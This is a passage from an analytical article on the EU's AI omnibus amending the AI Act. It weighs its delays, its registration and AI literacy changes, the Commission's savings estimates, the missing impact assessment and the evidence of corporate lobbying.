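The chief executives got no pause for general-purpose models. The duties for these models had started on 2 August 2025, more than three months before the Commission proposed the omnibus, and lawmakers kept that date. They had little reason to change it by then, because the missing code of practice had been published long before.

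The letter's third demand was "simplified and practical" rules with fewer overlaps. The companies got some changes and some promises. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must identify cases in which an Annex I product law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can skip the matching AI Act duty. It must also ask the standards bodies for standards that cover the AI Act and the product laws together. Lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component, so that AI used only for convenience or efficiency does not count as one unless its failure would endanger people.

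The CV company's paperwork is lighter, but its other obligations for hiring software are the same and now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026. Lawmakers also ignored Draghi's suggestion to base enforcement on assessment after the fact.

### The complaint that the law did too little

Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies about the EU's wider simplification campaign, and many found it too slow, costly and complicated, as Stan reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* (2026). Richard Longden of the chemicals company INEOS said the EU was "hardwired" to make rules and poor at removing them. Martynas Barysas of the employers' group BusinessEurope said efforts to cut burdens were "drowning in the inertia" of low-level talks. But they were talking about roughly a dozen omnibus bills, on subjects from chemicals to farming, so their complaints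 are weak evidence about the AI omnibus, which went from proposal to law in about eight months.

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo criticises the AI omnibus in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026). She welcomes the ban on nudifier tools because it closes a real gap, but thinks the rest mostly gave people more time. In her view, the Act's problems lie in its design. Its standards are meant to work across fields as different as healthcare and policing, so a standard that suits one may be almost useless in another. Some products need checks under several laws, but few outside bodies are qualified to carry them all out. She argues that a company unsure about the standards or checks in 2026 may be just as unsure when the new deadline arrives.

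She is right that the delay alone settles none of these questions, and right about the core duties for Annex III systems. But she understates the law's other changes. The machinery change and the wider permission to test for bias both alter the substance of the rules, whether or not they improve them. Her example of the 10^25 threshold for systemic risk is also weak. She says only a few leading developers can tell with confidence whether a model has passed it, but they are also the developers most likely to reach it, so the difficulty matters little to an ordinary start-up.

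Her criticism of sandboxes is stronger. A company that joins one accepts close supervision in return for guidance and protection from fines if it follows the agreed plan in good faith, but it remains liable for any harm it causes. The omnibus also gave member states until August 2027 to open their first sandbox, a year later than before. If a country uses all the extra time, its first sandbox will open only four months before the Annex III duties begin, which leaves little time to learn from it.

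Other help could also come late. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish its template for monitoring products after sale, three months before the CV company needs it. CEN and CENELEC were still working on the standards in September 2026, according to Verfassungsblog. If companies need twelve months to apply them, the standards for Annex III systems would have to be ready by about December 2026. The new date is fixed, so the duties will start even if the standards are unfinished. If the standards are late again, companies will have the same argument for a second delay.

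The Commission may also reopen the substance of the Act. Alongside the November 2025 package, it began a "digital fitness check", a review of how the EU's digital laws work together and their combined cost to companies. The public consultation ran until March 2026. Companies that wanted lighter duties as well as later ones can use the review to argue for them. If it leads to another bill before December 2027, lawmakers will again be revising the high-risk duties before any company has had to follow them.

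## Is the omnibus simplification, or deregulation won by lobbying?

Critics of the AI omnibus say that it cut protections as well as paperwork, that the Commission had little economic evidence for it, and that technology companies shaped the text. The Commission rejects this criticism. Its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the two digital bills, says the amendments "remain technical in their nature" and would "preserve the same standard for protections of fundamental rights".

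### Did lawmakers cut protections?

In November 2025, shortly before the Commission published the bills, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions warned in a joint statement of "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history". EDRi, in *Forthcoming Digital Omnibus would mark point of no return* (2025), put the number of signatories at 133 and cited leaked documents. The joint statement, Amnesty International's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights*, dealt mostly with online tracking and personal data. The companion bill, which is not yet law, covers those subjects, so the warning is a poor guide to the AI omnibus.

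On the AI Act, the signatories objected most to a plan to end registration for tools that providers judge exempt from the high-risk rules. They feared that companies could exempt themselves without the public or the authorities knowing. A regulator could still have demanded a provider's written assessment, but only after learning of the tool some other way. In *The Digital Omnibus*, written for the Civil Liberties Union for Europe, Simon compared the plan to letting food companies stop listing their ingredients.

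The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) oversees the EU's own institutions. In January 2026 they supported the aim of reducing burdens but warned against weakening fundamental rights, according to Pingen's *EDPB and EDPS Warn Against Weakening AI Act Safeguards* (2026). They advised lawmakers to keep registration and to allow sensitive data in bias tests only where strictly necessary, according to Digital Policy Alert's *EDPB and EDPS adopted Joint Opinion 1/2026 on Digital Omnibus on AI*. They also wanted companies to remain obliged to teach staff about AI.

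Lawmakers took much of this advice. They kept registration with fewer details, the strict test for sensitive data, and a weaker version of the staff duty. In the law's preamble, the European Union calls registration of these tools "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability", which had been the critics' argument. After Parliament voted for the shorter form, Amnesty International's *How EU proposals to "simplify" tech laws will roll back our rights* said that "the problems remain". Amnesty has a point, because outsiders can see which of the Act's exemptions a provider relies on but not why it thinks the tool qualifies.

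Some of the other objections were weaker. Simon imagined a fake video of a candidate admitting a crime just before an election, with no label because the omnibus had delayed the rules. But the delay covers only the machine-readable marks that existing tools must add to their output, and lawmakers shortened it to four months. The omnibus did not delay the separate duty to disclose a deepfake when publishing it, and a person trying to rig an election would probably ignore both rules. Simon also accused the Commission of weakening the fundamental rights impact assessment, in which public bodies and some companies work out whom a high-risk system could harm before they use it. The final law still requires this assessment, but lets them reuse parts of the one they already make under the GDPR. That is simplification, because it removes duplicate work and keeps the check.

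The change to the duty on staff AI literacy is harder to defend as simplification. Businesses had complained that they couldn't tell what level of knowledge would satisfy a regulator. Clear guidance could have solved that problem, but lawmakers instead removed any required level, citing the burden on smaller firms.

The delay also reduces protection, at least for a time. The European Commission admitted that postponement could hold back the Act's benefits for fundamental rights, but wrote that this "appears proportionate" because applying the rules without standards might be unworkable or extremely costly. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some reasons for the delay were "at least partially objective", though they worried about its effect on rights. If hiring software wrongly rejects someone in early 2027, equality law and the GDPR will still apply, but the AI Act's requirement to look for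 bias beforehand will not. Some of that protection will still be missing after the delay ends, because systems already on the market can escape the high-risk duties until their design changes significantly.

Lawyers for business have tended to side with the Commission. Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* describes the proposal as changing timing and procedure while leaving the high-risk duties alone. Lewis Silkin's *The EU Digital Omnibus* (2025) says that framing the proposal as a broad deregulatory turn "overstates it." Both firms were writing about the proposal, before lawmakers moved machinery out of the Act's direct reach. They are right that the list of duties for hiring or credit software survived, but a duty can remain in the law while fewer people benefit from it.

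### Where the savings come from

The European Commission expects the whole digital package to save businesses €5 billion by 2029. For the AI omnibus, it estimated the savings from only five changes, which total €297–433 million a year.

| Proposed change | Calculation | Yearly saving |
|---|---|---|
| Companies lose the duty to ensure staff know about AI | 222,750 companies × €1,000 | €222.75 million |
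| High-risk duties wait for standards or other support | 34% of €200–600 million | €68–204 million |
| AI Office takes over some supervision | 62 fewer public staff | €3.7 million |
| Small mid-caps get lighter paperwork | 1,250 companies × €2,000 | €2.5 million |
| Self-exempted systems need no registration | 1,485 companies × €100 | €148,500 |

The staff duty makes up between half and three-quarters of the total. The number of companies comes from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, which found that 13.5% of the 1.65 million businesses with at least ten staff use AI. The €1,000 per company is little more than a guess. In a survey of companies in the AI Pact, a voluntary scheme to prepare for the Act, 36% of respondents put their extra yearly cost at €10,000 or less. Officials thought the average would be much lower, because the survey overrepresented large companies and many firms train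 their staff anyway, so they settled on "up to" €1,000. At €200 per company, the saving would fall to about €45 million. Companies will in any case save less than the Commission forecast, because lawmakers kept a softer version of the duty.

The registration figure depends on more assumptions. Officials started with the same 222,750 companies and assumed that a third of them also develop AI, that 10% of those make something in a high-risk category, and that a fifth of these could claim an exemption. That gives 1,485 companies. Each would spend two and a half hours on the form at €40 an hour, so the saving is €100 per company and €148,500 in all.

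The saving would be small even with better data. If a quarter of the developers made high-risk systems, roughly the share that the appliedAI Institute found among German startups, it would still be only about €371,000. The Commission was willing to give up the public record of these tools for a saving that, by its own figure, is less than what Renda and colleagues estimate one firm with 50 staff would spend on compliance in its first year.

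The estimated saving from the delay is only slightly better founded. Officials took the compliance and checking costs from the 2021 impact assessment and assumed they would be 34% higher without standards. In the AI Pact survey, 20% of respondents expected an increase of more than 80%, 13% expected 50–80%, 27% expected 20–50% and 40% gave no figure. The average is exactly 34% if the top group counts as 80%, the next two groups count at their midpoints, and those who gave no figure count as expecting no increase. Excluding those who gave no figure raises the average to about 57%, so the Commission may have understated what companies feared. However, the percentages fit a group of just 15 or 30 respondents. The Commission also listed the saving as recurring every year, although a delay saves money only while it lasts, and only if the standards are ready when it ends.

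*The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), from the Jacques Delors Centre, a Berlin think tank, makes the larger objection that the Commission counted companies' savings but ignored what everyone else might lose. Without registration, regulators might spend more on finding risky systems, and the public would find it harder to learn about them. If governments took over encouraging training, they would have to pay for courses and materials. Companies that had prepared for August 2026 might have to redo some of the work. Under the Commission's own guidance, officials should weigh indirect costs and benefits alongside savings, so that "cost savings do not reduce regulatory benefits".

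The Jacques Delors Centre goes slightly too far in claiming that the Commission considered no costs for any amendment. For the AI Office, officials subtracted 55 new EU posts from the 117 national posts they expected governments to avoid. But they did not estimate the cost of weaker oversight, the most important cost for registration.

The think tank also fears that looser rules would help large American companies more than European ones, because the American firms have more lawyers to exploit loopholes. This concern applies more to the companion bill, since companies with huge stores of personal data would gain most from freer use of it. Much of the AI omnibus's relief on documents and fines is only for smaller companies.

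### Why was there no full impact assessment?

Before proposing a major law, the Commission normally carries out an impact assessment, which compares the costs and benefits of several options. It did not do one for the digital package, arguing that the changes were targeted and technical and "not prone to multiple policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared" (quoted by the Jacques Delors Centre).

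What happened next undermines that argument. The Commission proposed a movable date for the delay, lawmakers chose a fixed one, and Poland had suggested suspending penalties. Lawmakers could also keep, shorten or drop registration. An assessment could have compared all these options, including how many people each would leave without protection and for how long. It would also have taken time, and there was little left to pass the bill before 2 August 2026. Caroli suggested a separate bill on the dates, which would have left time to study the other changes.

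Critics often cite a finding against an earlier omnibus, on sustainability reporting. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, investigates complaints about EU institutions. In November 2025 she found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared that package, according to MLex's *EU commission mishandled urgent sustainability simplification rules, Ombudswoman says* (2025). The Commission had failed to justify the urgency and had given its own departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the draft. Her findings also covered urgent proposals on migration and farming. In The Brussels Times' *Ombudsman accuses EU Commission of cutting corners in urgent law-making*, she says the Commission used the "urgent" label to set aside public consultations and impact assessments.

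The European Ombudsman (2026) closed the inquiries in June after an "overall constructive reply", in which the Commission recognised that it should properly record and explain such exceptions. Her finding does not cover the AI omnibus. The Commission defended the earlier proposals as urgent and the AI omnibus as technical, and this time it held a public call for evidence, surveyed small firms and published its calculations. But the finding makes it harder to treat the missing assessment as a one-off. The Jacques Delors Centre points out that the Commission had announced a new approach to simplification that would avoid "unduly delaying the legislative process".

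### What the lobbying papers contain

The most detailed case for corporate influence is Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026). The two groups compared eight changes in the Commission's package, five on privacy and three on the AI Act, with what companies and trade associations had asked for. The Good Lobby (2026), which campaigns for fairer lobbying, counts seven of the eight as close matches. The exception appears to be the change on automated decisions, which the two groups attribute mainly to insurers.

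All three AI Act changes are among the matches. DIGITALEUROPE wanted to "abolish the mandatory registration of AI systems". Dot Europe, another association with large technology companies among its members, wanted to spare only providers that could justify their exemption, which is close to what the Commission proposed.

The technology association CCIA said "the first priority should be to delay AI Act implementation" until at least twelve months after guidance, codes or standards were available. DIGITALEUROPE wanted a delay until at least twelve months after the standards were available. Meta asked the EU to "pause the implementation and enforcement" of the Act and use the time for "meaningful reforms", so that Europe would not fall behind in AI.

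Google wanted developers of all AI systems to be able to use sensitive data for bias tests, and said this would "reduce the risk of AI models and systems perpetuating or amplifying societal discrimination". Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl reply that statistical corrections for bias often fail and give companies an excuse to collect more sensitive data. They go too far in saying that the change would allow companies to gather such data to train AI systems generally, because the rule permits its use only to find and correct bias.

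The groups also report that the digital industry's yearly spending on EU lobbying rose by about a third, from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million. These figures cover lobbying on every EU law that concerns the industry, so they indicate its overall effort but not what it gained on the AI Act.

Simon writes that the Trump administration also directly pressed the EU to relax its digital rules, and the Jacques Delors Centre describes threats of sanctions and retaliation over rules that hurt American companies. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl say the administration backed the campaign to delay the AI Act, but they don't show that its support changed the Commission's mind. The duties for general-purpose models, which matter most to the big American developers, began on time. The omnibus even gave the AI Office more power over chatbots that those developers build on their own models.

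### What does a match prove?

If a company asks for something and the Commission then proposes it, the company may have persuaded the Commission, or both may have reacted to the same problem. The delay fits the second explanation well. The standards were late, and several governments and European companies such as Lufthansa and Carrefour had called for a postponement. In one consultation, 77.5% of companies that develop AI named the timetable as their main difficulty. Many member states had also asked for more central supervision by the AI Office because they were short of money and experts.

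Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl took their AI Act quotations from answers to the European Commission's public call for evidence. Officials are supposed to read those answers and act on good ones. A fairer worry is whether they listened to one side more. The Commission recorded that consumer groups, other NGOs and some standards bodies had argued against slowing down because companies might stop investing in compliance, but it sided with business on the delay.

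The study also cannot show how often companies asked for changes and got nothing, because the researchers started with changes the Commission had made and looked for companies that had wanted them. Several demands failed. The Commission never proposed abolishing the whole register or granting the general pause Meta wanted. For Annex III systems, it proposed six months' notice rather than twelve, and lawmakers then replaced the notice period with a fixed date. If the standards appear in June 2027, DIGITALEUROPE's formula would start the duties for hiring software in June 2028 at the earliest, while the law starts them in December 2027.

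Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and signed the November statement, and their study ends by urging readers to fight the omnibus. These are reasons to check their interpretation, but not to dismiss the quotations, which link to the original papers.

The case for corporate influence is strongest on the proposal to drop registration. Late standards can't explain it, and the Commission itself estimated that the saving would be trivial. Industry had asked for the change, and officials repeated its argument that the burden was unjustified for systems that pose no significant risk. That argument assumes that providers judge the risk correctly. But the influence is clearer in the proposal than in the law. Meta had 38 meetings with members of far-right groups in the current Parliament, up from one in the whole previous term, and Parliament still voted to keep registration.

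According to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*, the consumer organisation BEUC said the deal that lawmakers reached in May 2026 weakened key protections, while the industry groups CCIA and DIGITALEUROPE called it a missed opportunity for deeper simplification. The industry's disappointment is weak evidence that its lobbying failed, because an association that wants more cuts has every reason to call the first round inadequate. The demands that lawmakers rejected are better evidence of whether it did.
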